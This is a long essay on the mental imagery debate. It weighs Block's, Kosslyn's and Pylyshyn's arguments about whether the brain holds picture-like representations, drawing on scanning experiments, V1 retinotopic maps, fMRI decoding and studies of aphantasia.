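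The Paraphernalia Objection becomes more pressing if Block is right that format depends on the reader. A brain with pictures must then have something that uses them as pictures, and nothing in Dennett's car uses the television under the bonnet that way. Block therefore can't reply that the pictures might be there whether or not anything uses them.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block and Kosslyn both answer the objection by appealing to mechanistic explanation, in which simple processes do the work of the inner eye. Two examples are Sober's counting of red squares and the program that checks for connected shapes. Rotation doesn't need special equipment either. To turn the H a quarter turn clockwise, a program can move the bit in row *r* and column *c* to row *c* and column 7 − *r*, counting both from zero. The result is 00 FF 18 18 18 18 FF 00, which a display would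 show as the capital I from earlier.

A machine can also recognise the letter without seeing it. It can compare the grid with a set of stored letters, cell by cell, and choose the one with the most matches. The H matches the stored H in all 64 cells and the stored I in only 32.

These methods are too crude to explain what people do. The rotation program makes a quarter turn without passing through the angles in between, so it doesn't explain why response times rise steadily with the angle, as Shepard and Metzler found. The recognition program fails if the letter moves. An H one cell further to the left matches the stored H in only 36 cells, hardly better than the I.

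So the examples show that a picture can be useful without a little person to look at it, but they don't show that the brain has the right mechanisms. Pictorialists have to describe processes that can handle moved, tilted and partly hidden shapes, and then find evidence that the brain uses them. If their account relies at any point on a process that simply "sees" what the image shows, Dennett's complaint applies again.

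### How far the reply goes

Block's reply undermines the assumption that an inspector would notice pictures if they were there. It gives a reason to think that, in the earlier calculation, *m* (the chance of missing real pictures) is close to 1, as it is for sentences. If so, the search favours neither side.

The reply gives no evidence that there are pictures in the brain. If nobody knows what reads a set of bytes, they could just as well be text as a picture. Even in the 1970s, people could reject the objections to mental pictures without believing in the pictures. *Ordinary Pictures, Mental Representations, and Logical Forms* agrees with Sober that the traditional objections fail and that the evidence for pictures in the brain, as he presented it, was inconclusive at best. Block has more recently argued that perception is iconic, meaning roughly picture-like, but he bases this on experimental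 evidence, not on his answer to the No Seeum objection.

The reply also makes it harder for pictorialists to establish their view by inspecting the brain. Suppose an inspector found brain tissue in which active cells formed the outline of an H whenever someone looked at an H. By Block's principle, this would not settle whether the brain used the pattern as a picture. The H could be like Sober's red canvas, or like the screen under the bonnet of Dennett's car.

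### When neural activity counts as a representation

Block concluded that inspectors can't easily tell which structures in the brain are representations, let alone what kind they are. He has since worked on the first problem with several neuroscientists. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Pohl, Block and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence that bear on it, which they call sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality.

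The first three have mathematical definitions. Let *s* be the feature of interest, such as whether an apple is ripe, *r* the neural response, and *n* some other feature, such as the colour of the packaging. *H* is entropy, which measures how uncertain something is. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given that we already know". Then:

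- sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*)
- specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*)
- invariance = 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*)

Suppose half the apples are ripe, so *H*(*s*) is 1 bit, and the neural response has four equally common levels, so *H*(*r*) is 2 bits. The two higher levels occur only with ripe apples and the two lower ones only with unripe apples. The response therefore carries 1 bit of information about ripeness. Its sensitivity is 1/1, or 100 percent, but its specificity is only 1/2, because half of its variation is unrelated to ripeness. The invariance to packaging is 0 if the colour of the packaging accounts for all the remaining variation, and 1 if that variation is random noise.

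Such measures can mislead if researchers overlook a relevant feature. If the red apples in an experiment also tend to be ripe, a response to redness will seem to be a response to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues recommend varying the two separately, for example by including ripe green apples. The chip's transistors posed a similar problem, since their activity varied with the screen's brightness but played no direct part in producing it.

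Functionality, which the spillover activity in the apple experiment lacked, is different because it concerns causes. The best evidence for it comes from changing the response directly while leaving everything else alone. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated monkey neurons that respond most to motion in one direction. The monkeys became more likely to report seeing motion in that direction. This is much more informative than disabling a transistor and finding that Donkey Kong won't start. That failure shows that the chip needs the transistor to run the game, but not what the transistor stands for, if anything. The monkeys could still do the task, and their answers changed as one would expect if the neurons represented motion in that direction.

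Pohl and colleagues do not expect every representation to score perfectly. Neurons are noisy, which lowers specificity, and people can represent things inaccurately. Someone who is bad at telling trees apart may still represent trees as beeches, even if they are often wrong. A response that carries information about a feature only during certain tasks may still represent that feature, because the brain might do so only when it needs to.

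These measures could help a researcher decide which parts of the brain represent something, but they don't reveal the format. A response could score well on all four measures whether it worked like part of a picture or like a word. The measures are also hard to apply to mental images. The paper focuses on representations that carry information about the state of the world, and notes that people can imagine things whatever the world is like. When someone in an empty room imagines a ripe apple, there is no apple for the neural response to be sensitive to. A researcher would have to compare the response with what the person was asked to imagine or what they say they imagined.

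## The view that images are spatial in function and not in tissue

The program that found that the H was connected treated its bits as a grid, although no part of the memory was H-shaped. Kosslyn's 1970s theory of imagery makes a similar claim about people. On this theory, an image of a horse is spatial because of how the mind reads and changes it, and nothing in the brain has to be horse-shaped.

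The theory relies on the idea of a functional space, a set of locations where the distances between them depend on how they are processed, whatever their physical positions. Suppose ten parents pass on news of a school closure by telephone, each calling the next name on a list. The second and third parents are neighbours in the chain even if they live at opposite ends of town. The tenth parent is the furthest from the first, because the news takes nine calls to arrive.

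### Two conditions for depicting something

Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) call images "quasi-pictorial", since nobody can hang one on a wall. They claim that images nevertheless depict things, which comes down to two conditions:

1. Each part of the representation stands for a part of the object.
2. Distances between parts of the representation preserve the distances between the corresponding parts of the object.

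The rear of someone's image of a car represents the rear of the car. By contrast, "my" is part of the phrase "my car" but doesn't represent any part of the car. Kosslyn and his co-authors credit this example to Block.

Pylyshyn replies that parts match parts in any system where the content of a whole depends on the contents of its parts. In the sentence about the seating plan, "Dick Cheney" stands for part of the scene. That is true, but Kosslyn's condition covers every part. Almost any piece cut from a photograph still shows some of the scene, whereas "is sitting to the" represents no part of it. The condition therefore excludes ordinary sentences, but it doesn't clearly exclude a long list that gives the shade of each point on a separate line. Excluding such a list depends largely on the second condition.

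In its strictest form, the second condition requires that *D* = *k* × *d* for every pair of parts, where *d* is the distance between two parts of the object, *D* is the distance between the corresponding parts of the image, and *k* is a constant scale factor. For example, if a hut is 4 cm from a tree and 8 cm from a lake, the lake must be twice as far from the hut in the image as the tree is.

Kosslyn and his co-authors claim that the mind processes an image as a layout in ordinary space, even if the layout is wrong. They allow that a New Yorker's image of the United States might make Manhattan's last few blocks as wide as the distance from Nebraska to the Pacific.

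They also infer from the two conditions that an image can't show a shape without giving it a size and an orientation, whereas the word "triangle" specifies neither.

### The 1979 computer model

Kosslyn's group wrote a computer program to show that such a system could work. The program no longer needed the cathode ray tube from their original comparison.

The program's image is a pattern of filled cells in a grid called the surface matrix. This grid corresponds to what they call the visual buffer, a short-term store that they think people also use for seeing. Cell activity decreases from the centre of the grid towards the edges. The grid has limited resolution, so small images lose detail. An image starts to fade as soon as the program has drawn it.

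The program draws images from two kinds of long-term file. One kind records what an object looks like as a list of points, each with a distance *r* from a centre and an angle θ. The program doubles every *r* to draw the object twice as large, and adds the same amount to every θ to tilt it. The other kind contains facts in a language-like format, such as that a chair has a cushion that goes flush on the seat. On this theory, therefore, not all memory is pictorial, and even images are not stored as pictures.

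These are the main procedures:

| Procedure | What it does |
|---|---|
| PICTURE | Fills cells of the grid from a stored list of points |
| FIND | Tests the filled cells for a pattern, such as the seat of a chair |
| PUT | Works out where a part belongs and how large to draw it |
| SCAN | Slides the points across the grid to bring a different part to the centre |
| ZOOM | Moves the points outward from the centre |
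| ROTATE | Moves the points around a pivot |

To form a detailed image of a chair, the program first uses PICTURE to draw a rough outline. It then looks up the fact about the cushion. FIND searches the grid for the seat by testing for patterns of points, and PUT uses the result to place the cushion, which PICTURE then draws. If the image is too small for FIND to locate the seat, the program leaves out the cushion. Kosslyn's group use this to explain their findings that people form small images faster than large ones and have more trouble seeing details in them.

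SCAN, ZOOM and ROTATE normally work in small steps, so larger changes take more steps and more time. This is how the model explains the steady rise in Shepard and Metzler's rotation times.

Neighbouring cells don't have to be next to each other in the computer's memory, just as vertical neighbours in the H were eight bits apart. A programmer could scatter the cells at random and keep a table of their addresses. SCAN would still move the chair in the same way, as long as it used the table to find the next cell. An engineer who looked at the memory chips would see no chair, whether or not the cells were scattered.

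### Scanning an imagined island

If people's images are in a space like this, moving attention farther across an image should take longer. Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, tested this with a map of a fictional island that showed a hut, a tree, a rock, a well, a lake, sand and grass. The 21 distances between pairs of these seven locations all differed by at least half a centimetre.

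Eleven students learned the map by drawing it from memory until every location was within 0.64 cm of the right place, which took them between two and five drawings. On each trial, they pictured the map and focused on an object whose name they heard on a recording. A few seconds later they heard the name of a second object. If it was on the map, they had to imagine a black speck "zipping" to it in a straight line and press a button when the speck arrived; otherwise they pressed another button. The second object was absent from the map on half of the 84 trials.

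Times rose linearly with distance. Across pairs, the correlation between distance and average time was 0.97, so distance accounted for about 94 percent of the variation in the averages. Students made mistakes on only 1.3 percent of trials.

A second group of eleven students learned the same map and focused on the first object, but then only had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second object was on the map. They were faster, and the correlation between response time and distance fell to 0.09. This suggests that the distance effect appears when people use the image and doesn't come from the way they store facts about the map, since both groups had learned it in the same way.

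The speck is an obvious weakness, because anyone who imagines a moving speck will probably make it take longer to cover a longer distance. A third group of students therefore heard nothing about specks or scanning. These students enlarged the first object until it filled the image, then had to "see" the second object before responding. Their response times still rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.89. Kosslyn and his colleagues had expected the effect to disappear, so it is hard to argue that they coached the students into producing it.

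Another experiment tested whether people were going through a list of objects in which distant objects were further apart. Twelve students scanned along an imagined line to a letter, with zero, one or two other letters in between. Extra letters added time, but so did extra distance when the number of letters was the same. This rules out a plain ordered list, but not a list that includes coordinates and a program that works through them gradually.

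### Ten cells and two ways to cross them

Pylyshyn doesn't dispute that people take longer to scan further across an image. He disputes that a functional space explains it.

A row of ten cells numbered 0 to 9 could have the hut in cell 0, the tree in cell 3 and the lake in cell 9. One routine starts at the hut and reads each cell in turn until it reaches its target. Another has a record of where each object is and reads that cell immediately. A third, which a programmer would have no reason to write, waits for ten steps minus the target's distance from the hut and then reads the target's cell.

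| Routine | Steps from hut to tree | Steps from hut to lake |
|---|---|---|
| Read every cell on the way | 3 | 9 |
| Jump to the target's address | 1 | 1 |
| Wait 10 minus the distance, then jump | 8 | 2 |

All three routines use the same grid with the same contents, but the time rises with distance in the first, stays the same in the second, and falls in the third. The grid therefore doesn't explain why people's times rise. The program matches people's times because the programmer chose the first routine to fit them. Likewise, in the parents' telephone chain, the news reaches the tenth parent last because of the rule about whom to call. The first parent could ignore the rule and call the tenth directly.

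If the ten cells instead occupied a literal space, as patches on a magnetic tape with one reading head, the tape would have to wind past eight other cells to get from the hut to the lake. The time this took would be the distance divided by the speed of the tape, whatever the programmer wanted.

Pictorialists therefore face a dilemma. If they say that images occupy a real surface in the brain, they can explain the scanning times, but they need to find the surface. If they say that the space is only functional, they don't need a surface, but their theory is compatible with any scanning times. Pylyshyn adds that a descriptionalist could impose the same restrictions on a set of sentences, by proposing that the mind stores the names of places in a list and has to go through every name between the first place and the second. This would be ad hoc, but he thinks it is no more so than requiring a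 program to read every cell of a grid.

Sterelny comes to a similar conclusion in *The Imagery Debate*. He thinks Kosslyn's model makes pictorialism intelligible but takes away its explanatory power. The ten cells show how both could be true. The grid gives a clear sense in which something without a visible shape can be spatial, which is an achievement because many people thought inner pictures made no sense. But it does so by removing the physical constraints that would have made the prediction about scanning follow from the theory.

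This view also risks circularity. Since *D* is not a number of centimetres, pictorialists have to say how to measure it. If *D* is just the number of steps that scanning takes, saying that people take longer because *D* is greater only means that they take longer because there are more steps. To avoid this, pictorialists need a second way to measure distance in the image that agrees with the first.

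Kosslyn and colleagues asked people to imagine walking towards an object until it was too big to fit in the image, then used the object's size and imagined distance to estimate the widest angle the image could cover. They got similar estimates by timing how long people took to scan the longest line that would fit, and by asking people to show the size of the image with their hands. This agreement is some evidence that all three tasks draw on the same space. However, people know roughly how much they can see at once in real life, and they may have relied on that knowledge in every task.

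### Lights, compass directions and road signs

Pylyshyn thinks people take longer to scan further across a mental image because they are simulating a look across a real map, which they know takes longer over greater distances. He calls this knowledge tacit because people can use it without being able to state it. He contrasts it with cognitive architecture, the properties of the mind that don't change directly when someone's knowledge or goals change.

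He illustrates the difference with a box that sends English words in Morse code, using long and short pulses. Two short pulses stand for "i" and one stands for "e", so two short pulses usually come before a single one, except after the pulses for "c". An engineer could search the wiring for the cause of this order and never find it, because the order comes from English spelling. If the box sent words in another language, the order would change although the wiring stayed the same.

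Pylyshyn recommends testing whether an effect comes from knowledge or architecture by changing what people believe about the situation or the task. If the effect changes in a way that makes sense given the new beliefs, he calls it cognitively penetrable and concludes that it isn't due to the architecture alone.

Zenon Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon tested mental scanning with a map that had lights at its landmarks. Turning on one light turned off another at the same moment. People who had used the real map then imagined it and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light come on. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights. In another experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map and then gave the compass direction from a second place back to the first. Distance again made no difference, although they had to consider the map from the second place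 to answer.

The experiment with the lights shows that people don't have to scan. Kosslyn's model allows for this, because it can change an image in two ways. A "shift" moves the image in small steps, and a "blink" erases it and draws a new one in the right position. A blink should take about the same time however far apart the two places are, so people who imagined the lights may have used blinks. The compass experiment is more of a problem for the model, since nobody told people to imagine a sudden change. But they may have worked out the direction without an image, from remembered facts such as the tree being north of the hut, much as the students in the fast-decision group seem to have done. Pylyshyn asked them to use their image, but it is difficult to check whether people have followed such an instruction, in his experiments or in Kosslyn's.

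Allowing both shifts and blinks makes the model harder to refute, because it can then explain both times that rise with distance and times that don't. It can still be refuted, though. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shift takes 0.5 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per centimetre, and a blink always takes 1.5 seconds. Shifts would then be faster below 10 cm and blinks faster above it. Kosslyn's group reported early results with this pattern.

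In another study, Richman, Mitchell and Reznick used a map with two roads of equal length, one marked with a sign as 80 miles and the other as 20 miles. People took longer to scan the 80-mile road, although the two roads would be equally long in a faithful image. Kosslyn's group replied that people may change their times when an experiment encourages them to, but this doesn't show that they do so in ordinary scanning experiments. They said that long division would also slow people down, yet nobody concludes that people do more long division when they scan further. This is a fair reply to the claim that all scanning results are artefacts, but the result still shows that distance in the image doesn't determine scanning time by itself.

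Kosslyn's group also tested how reliable people's predictions are. They described a scanning experiment to 26 people and mentioned that objects close together might be hard to see distinctly. They predicted that scanning short distances would take 2.32 seconds and long ones 1.28 seconds, the reverse of the pattern in the real experiments. So a hint in the question can change what people predict. Pylyshyn would reply that his explanation concerns what people know about how things look, not what they expect psychologists to find.

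Borst and Kosslyn (2008) compared scanning in imagery with scanning in perception. In their first experiment, scanning times rose with distance at comparable rates in both. In the second, people had to create their images from long-term memory, and they scanned them more slowly. In both experiments, scanning rates in the imagery tasks were highly correlated with those in the perceptual tasks. This makes Pylyshyn's explanation less attractive, because people would need fairly detailed tacit knowledge to produce such a close match. But the match could also arise if imagery and vision share a mechanism that isn't pictorial.

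### How to tell whether the operations are fixed

Pictorialists can answer the dilemma by saying that nobody chooses the mind's routines. A programmer can write any of the three routines for crossing ten cells, but a person's brain may have only the first. If so, the theory rules out some timings, even though the space is functional.

Kosslyn and colleagues give a similar answer in their 1979 paper. They predict that beliefs and intentions can't change the spatial structure of the visual buffer, so nobody can make it four-dimensional or choose where it is sharpest. They do expect beliefs to affect the procedures that draw and transform images, since imagery would be useless for planning if people couldn't decide what to imagine. But these procedures may be built from simple, fixed operations, such as moving a connected region of points by a set amount. People could then choose which operations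 to use and in what order, but couldn't move scattered points different distances in different directions in a single step.

They also reject the demand that a spatial structure be one of the mind's most basic mechanisms. A program can define a grid using simpler instructions and still rotate an image because of how the grid works. This seems right, but it helps their case only if the rest of the program has to use the grid according to the arrangement of its cells. If another routine can ignore that arrangement, the arrangement doesn't explain the timing.

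One way to test whether the operations are fixed is to give people good reasons to do without them. If people who believed that a speck could jump instantly, and who had an incentive to respond quickly, still took longer over greater distances, this would count against the tacit knowledge explanation, but it would not establish pictorialism. Pylyshyn himself thinks mental rotation is probably not cognitively penetrable, but he attributes this to limits on working memory that would apply whatever the format. Likewise, someone who fails to imagine a four-dimensional block might just not know what it would look like.

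Effects that people have no reason to simulate would be better evidence. In the 1979 model, rotating a large image takes longer than rotating a small one because the program processes more cells at every step. Kosslyn's group report that Shwartz found the same effect in people, using images of equal complexity. If images were descriptions with a separate entry for size, we would have no reason to expect this effect. The result isn't decisive, because large objects are often heavier and slower to turn in real life, and people may have imagined them that way.

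Kosslyn's group found that when people scan an imagined scene in depth, the time they take depends on three-dimensional distance. The grid is flat, so the group suggests that changes in depth take place in the long-term files, which store coordinates. If that is right, even in their own theory, the grid isn't needed to explain every case in which scanning time rises with distance.

The most direct evidence would come from how cells are connected. If the parents in the telephone chain have only private lines, each running from one house to the next, the first parent can't call the tenth directly, and the news has to pass through every house in between. Where the houses are still doesn't matter. A brain could work like this if each cell in its image space could pass activity only to a few others, even if these were not the closest ones in the tissue. Such a space falls between the two options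 in Pylyshyn's dilemma. It needs no picture-shaped surface, but its wiring makes greater distances take longer to cross. Kosslyn's scanning times are compatible with such wiring, but they are also compatible with a person who can jump between locations and chooses to scan.

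## Whether the maps in visual cortex are the missing pictures

Some pictorialists answer the No Seeum objection more directly than by appealing to a functional space. They point to the primary visual cortex, or V1, as a surface where they think pictures form. V1 is a sheet of tissue at the back of the brain that most visual information passes through on its way to the rest of the visual cortex. When a monkey looks at a pattern, a related pattern of activity spreads across the sheet, and experimenters have photographed it. Kosslyn came to think that areas like V1 literally use space to represent space, and that people use them for mental images as well as for seeing. If he is right, the inspector missed the pictures for lack of the right equipment.

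### How the map works and what it distorts

The lens of the eye projects an image onto the retina. Neighbouring parts of the retina send signals, through a relay deeper in the brain, to neighbouring parts of V1, where each cell responds to a small patch of the visual field. This makes V1 a topographic map, a sheet of brain tissue in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of what is sensed. Neuroscientists call this map retinotopic because it follows the layout of the retina.

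The map is split between the hemispheres, each of which processes the opposite half of the visual field. If someone looks at the centre of a large capital H, each hemisphere gets one upright and half the crossbar. V1 also lies in and around a deep groove, so the pattern is folded until someone flattens the tissue, physically or by computer.

The scale varies too. In V1, the centre of gaze takes up far more than its share of tissue, a distortion that Hubel and Wiesel (1979), in *Brain mechanisms of vision*, compare to the enlarged Greenland on a Mercator projection. *The visual field representation in striate cortex of the macaque monkey* reports recordings showing that V1 also devotes more tissue to the lower half of the visual field than to the upper half, and that the amount of stretching often depends on the direction of measurement. Individual monkeys differ considerably in these respects.

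The enlargement of the centre follows a simple rule. Vision scientists measure distances in the visual field in degrees, and a thumb at arm's length is about 2 degrees wide. Oxford University Press' *Seeing Images on the Cortex* gives the example of rings 2.5, 5 and 10 degrees from the point of gaze, which end up about equally far apart in V1. Each doubling of the distance from the point of gaze covers the same distance *k* on the cortex, so a place *r* degrees out lies at

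*x* = *k* × log₂(*r* / 2.5)

measured from the 2.5-degree ring. The rule can't hold at the very centre, because it would put the point of gaze infinitely far away.

So the gap between 5 and 10 degrees is the same size in the cortex as the gap between 2.5 and 5 degrees, although it is twice as large in the visual field. If Kosslyn's condition that distances in an image preserve distances in the object requires strict proportion, V1 does not meet it. Apart from the split, V1 preserves mainly which places are next to each other.

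### Rings and rays in a monkey's cortex

*Deoxyglucose analysis of retinotopic organization in primate striate cortex* (Tootell, Silverman and colleagues, 1982) contains the best-known photographs of this map. The experimenters gave monkeys 2-deoxyglucose, a sugar that active brain cells take up and trap, labelled with radioactive carbon. The monkeys looked at a target made of a few rings and rays of flickering checks. The experimenters then removed the brain and made an autoradiograph, an image produced on film by the tissue's radioactivity. The regions that had been active came out dark.

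In the picture that Oxford University Press reproduces, the target's three rings appear as three roughly vertical stripes, more or less evenly spaced, and the rays as roughly parallel horizontal stripes. Tootell and his co-authors called the organisation of the tissue "surprisingly well ordered". But the order is not perfect. In a longer study, *Functional anatomy of macaque striate cortex. II. Retinotopic organization* (1988), Tootell, Switkes and colleagues found more magnification along the vertical than along the horizontal in the central half of V1.

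Hanrahan (2005) notes that the dark bands look hatched and asks whether the hatching is real. It probably is. The monkey had only one eye open, and cells that prefer the left eye alternate in narrow strips with cells that prefer the right. The gaps in the bands therefore reflect which eye was open, not a feature of the target.

Anyone who saw the film without knowing about the experiment would probably guess that the monkey had looked at a grid. The experimenters recognised rings and rays because they had chosen the target and knew roughly how the retina maps onto V1. They had spaced the rings so that each was twice as far out as the last, which is why the stripes are evenly spaced. The photograph refutes the claim that nobody can find anything picture-like in a brain, but it supports Block's point that recognising a picture requires knowing the system it belongs to.

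Researchers can see the map in people without removing tissue by using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. For *Functional analysis of primary visual cortex (V1) in humans*, Tootell, Hadjikhani and colleagues showed volunteers flickering wedges, rings and circles. The wedges produced parallel stripes of activity in V1, and the rings produced stripes at right angles to them. Circles whose size increased with distance from the center of gaze produced round patches of roughly equal width.

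They also found the blind spot, a patch about 5 degrees across where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the retina detects nothing. Volunteers looked at a field of flickering checks with one eye at a time, switching eyes every 16 seconds, and each eye's blind spot showed up in V1. Yet people who close one eye don't notice a hole in what they see. Someone who treated V1 as a screen showing what the person sees would wrongly expect them to notice one. Tootell and colleagues found no gap for the blind spot in V2, the next visual area.

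### From a visible pattern to a picture the brain uses

Pictorialists can make three different claims about such a pattern, and each needs its own evidence. (A decoder is a program that learns to predict from brain activity what someone is seeing or imagining.)

| Claim | What would support it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An experimenter can see a pattern that corresponds to the scene | A scan or photograph that matches the scene once the distortions of the map are known | Knowing the answer in advance |
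| A decoder can recover a picture from the activity | Recognisable reconstructions of new scenes | A decoder that supplies the picture from its own training |
| The brain reads the activity as a picture | Changing one part of the activity changes the matching part of what the person sees or imagines, and later processes depend on which parts are neighbours | Activity that matches the scene but that nothing uses in this way |

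The monkey experiment strongly supports the claim that a pattern is visible during vision. To support the same claim for imagery, researchers have to find the pattern when there is nothing in front of the person's eyes.

### Imagining objects at different sizes

In 1995, Kosslyn and colleagues used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer, to scan people as they visualised objects at different sizes with their eyes closed. Activity was greater towards the back of the region around V1 when people imagined small objects, and further forward when they imagined large ones, as happens when people see small and large objects. An earlier PET study of seven volunteers, *Retinotopic organization of human visual cortex*, had shown that moving a real stimulus from the centre of the visual field to the edge moved the response in the brain.

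The activity appeared when the group compared imagery with hearing the same spoken cues without forming images. It didn't appear when they compared imagery with rest, because the visual cortex was already active during rest. The choice of comparison is one reason early scanning studies disagreed about whether imagery involves V1.

Kosslyn's group concluded that imagery involves "depictive" representations and not only language-like descriptions. Pylyshyn objects that the activity only moved when the image was larger. He argues that it should have covered a larger area if the cortex were a display on which distances stand for distances.

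This demand is too strong for V1. If every point on the outline of a cat is 5 degrees from the centre, doubling the outline's size puts every point 10 degrees out. By the logarithmic rule, the whole outline then moves a distance *k* along the cortex without getting any longer. The same would happen with a real cat. In the human fMRI study, the bigger circles further out likewise took up no more cortex than the smaller ones near the centre.

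But the same arithmetic makes it harder for pictorialists to explain their own results. Kosslyn argues that people see details more easily in large images because the details have more room. On V1's map, a whisker that doubles in size while moving twice as far from the centre of the visual field gets about the same amount of cortex. It gains room only near the centre, where the rule breaks down.

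Scanning times raise a similar problem. Suppose attention started 2.5 degrees from the centre of the visual field and moved straight outwards, crossing V1 at a steady speed.

| End point | Distance in the visual field | Distance on the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 2.5 degrees | *k* |
| 10 degrees | 7.5 degrees | 2*k* |
| 20 degrees | 17.5 degrees | 3*k* |

Scanning times would then be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 for distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 7. In the imagined-island experiment, however, times rose linearly with distance on the map. Kosslyn's model avoids this mismatch by sliding the image until the target reaches the centre. But a pattern sliding towards the centre of V1 would have to stretch, and some process would have to control the stretching. Physical distance would no longer explain the timing by itself, which was supposed to be the advantage of a real surface.

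A second study by Kosslyn's group, published in 1999, tested whether the activity contributes to imagery. People memorised sets of stripes, then closed their eyes and compared them, for example by deciding which set had longer stripes. PET showed activity in V1. In a separate experiment, five people did the same task after repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which magnetic pulses through the skull disrupt the tissue underneath. They did worse than after sham stimulation, both when they imagined the stripes and when they looked at them.

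Disrupting V1, like stimulating a monkey's motion-sensitive neurons, gives better evidence than recording from it. But the sample is tiny, and the pulses can affect neighbouring areas. The result also provides little evidence about format, because disrupting V1 would make people worse at comparing the stripes even if V1 held descriptions of them.

### Reconstructing imagined letters

Later experiments tried to recover the imagined shape itself. In 2019, Senden and colleagues scanned six people with a very powerful fMRI machine while they imagined the letters H, T, S and C. The researchers had already worked out which part of the visual field each voxel, a small block of tissue in the scan, responded to when people looked at real stimuli. They then took each voxel's activity during imagery and plotted it at that location. The plots preserved the overall shapes of the letters.

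This is the closest thing there is to a photograph of a mental image. The plotting procedure had no information about what an H looks like, so the shape must have come from the brain activity and the map. The result is strong evidence that early visual cortex can have a pattern that corresponds to the imagined shape.

The group also trained a neural network on brain activity from people looking at letters, then used it to convert activity recorded during imagery into the activity that seeing the letter would produce. This made letters recognisable even from a single attempt at imagining them, but it is weaker evidence for pictures in the brain, because the network may supply some of the shape. Similarly, a printer that receives 48, the hexadecimal ASCII code for H, can print a perfect H, but the shape comes from the printer's font, not the code.

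Most decoding studies train a program only to choose between a few options, which requires much less information than reconstructing the image. On the eight-by-eight display, for example, the H lights two cells in the top row, while the I leaves that row dark. A program could tell the letters apart every time by checking just one of those two cells. So even if a decoder always identifies which of two patterns someone is imagining, that doesn't show that the rest of the pattern is in visual cortex.

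A decoder can also work without using the layout of the tissue. If researchers shuffled the list of voxels the same way for every scan and retrained the decoder, it would do just as well. Its success shows that the voxels carry the information, but not that the brain uses their locations.

Some decoders trained only on brain activity recorded while people see things also work on activity recorded while they imagine things. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* cites several such studies as evidence that perception and imagery use partly overlapping representations. Block calls this claim Overlap, and it leaves open whether the shared representations are pictures.

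### Decoding in people who report no images

People with aphantasia have little or no voluntary imagery. Researchers usually identify them with a questionnaire about vividness, but *Missing images* also mentions physical signs: their pupils contract less when they try to imagine something, and the attempt has less effect on what they perceive next. If activity in V1 were enough to produce an experienced image, people with aphantasia should lack that activity too.

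The maps in visual cortex don't seem to be the missing pictures. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, scanned people while they looked at patterns or tried to imagine them. According to UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), the patterns were coloured stripes, and 14 of the participants had aphantasia and 18 did not. A decoder using only V1 data was equally good in both groups at identifying what people were trying to imagine.

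A decoder could generalize between seen and imagined patterns in people with ordinary imagery, but not in people with aphantasia. In people with aphantasia, imagery signals were on the same side of the brain as the imagined pattern (ipsilateral), although V1 normally processes the opposite side of the visual field. Their V1 also responded less when they looked at real patterns.

Joel Pearson, who co-authored the study, thinks people with aphantasia have "images of a sort" that are too weak or distorted to become conscious. In Live Science's *People who can't 'see with their mind's eye' have different wiring*, he calls the signal in V1 "pictorial". Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, reply that such activity shouldn't count as unconscious imagery, because it lacks the resemblance to perception that imagery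 normally has.

The decoding results don't justify the word "pictorial", because a decoder could identify green vertical stripes from a neural code that worked like the phrase "green vertical stripes". But if a decoder trained on seeing fails on imagining, that doesn't show that the code isn't pictorial either. The printer that reads bytes as columns turns the display's H into something like an I, yet both machines use the bytes as a picture. Similarly, if pictures formed in the wrong half of V1 in someone with aphantasia, a decoder trained on vision might fail on them.

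Other studies of aphantasia disagree about when the activity appears:

- Cabbai and colleagues, in *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery*, compared people with and without imagery. As *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* reports, a decoder succeeded in V1 when people with aphantasia listened to evocative sounds such as a cat's meow. It did no better than chance when they deliberately tried to imagine things.
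- Hong and Yoon (2026), in *Aphantasia*, scanned four people, three of whom had aphantasia. They could decode the orientation of striped patterns from early visual cortex in all four, whether people saw the stripes, remembered them for 11 seconds or imagined them after seeing an arrow.
- *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* compared strong and weak imagers who had to remember images for a short time. The researchers reconstructed the remembered images equally accurately in both groups, and the information they recovered closely tracked how precise people's memories were.

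Cabbai's result conflicts with the other findings on deliberate imagery. The tasks may explain the difference, since stripes are easier to keep in mind than a scene with a cat in it, but with groups this small it could also be chance. The memory study suggests that people could use detailed information in early visual cortex without experiencing an image. There is fairly good evidence, then, that decodable activity in V1 isn't enough for someone to experience an image. Pictorialism about the underlying representation could still be true, because pictures could be unconscious, but finding such activity wouldn't explain why imagining something feels like seeing it.

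### Imagery without early visual cortex

If mental images are patterns in V1, people who lose V1 should lose their images. Pylyshyn cites several patients who were blinded by damage to the visual cortex but could still form images. He adds that blind people show virtually all the standard effects found in imagery experiments, including those on response times.

Some people with cortical blindness still have part of V1, and that part might be enough for imagery. But this reply is awkward for anyone who thinks vision and imagery use the same display, because what remains is evidently not enough for vision. Pictorialists can also point to a patient of Farah and colleagues, who developed tunnel vision after surgeons removed one of her occipital lobes, and whose mental images became narrower too. Pylyshyn notes that almost a year passed between the operation and the imagery tests. By then she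 knew how the world looked to her, so when asked how far away an imagined horse would be when it overflowed her image, she may have simulated what she would see.

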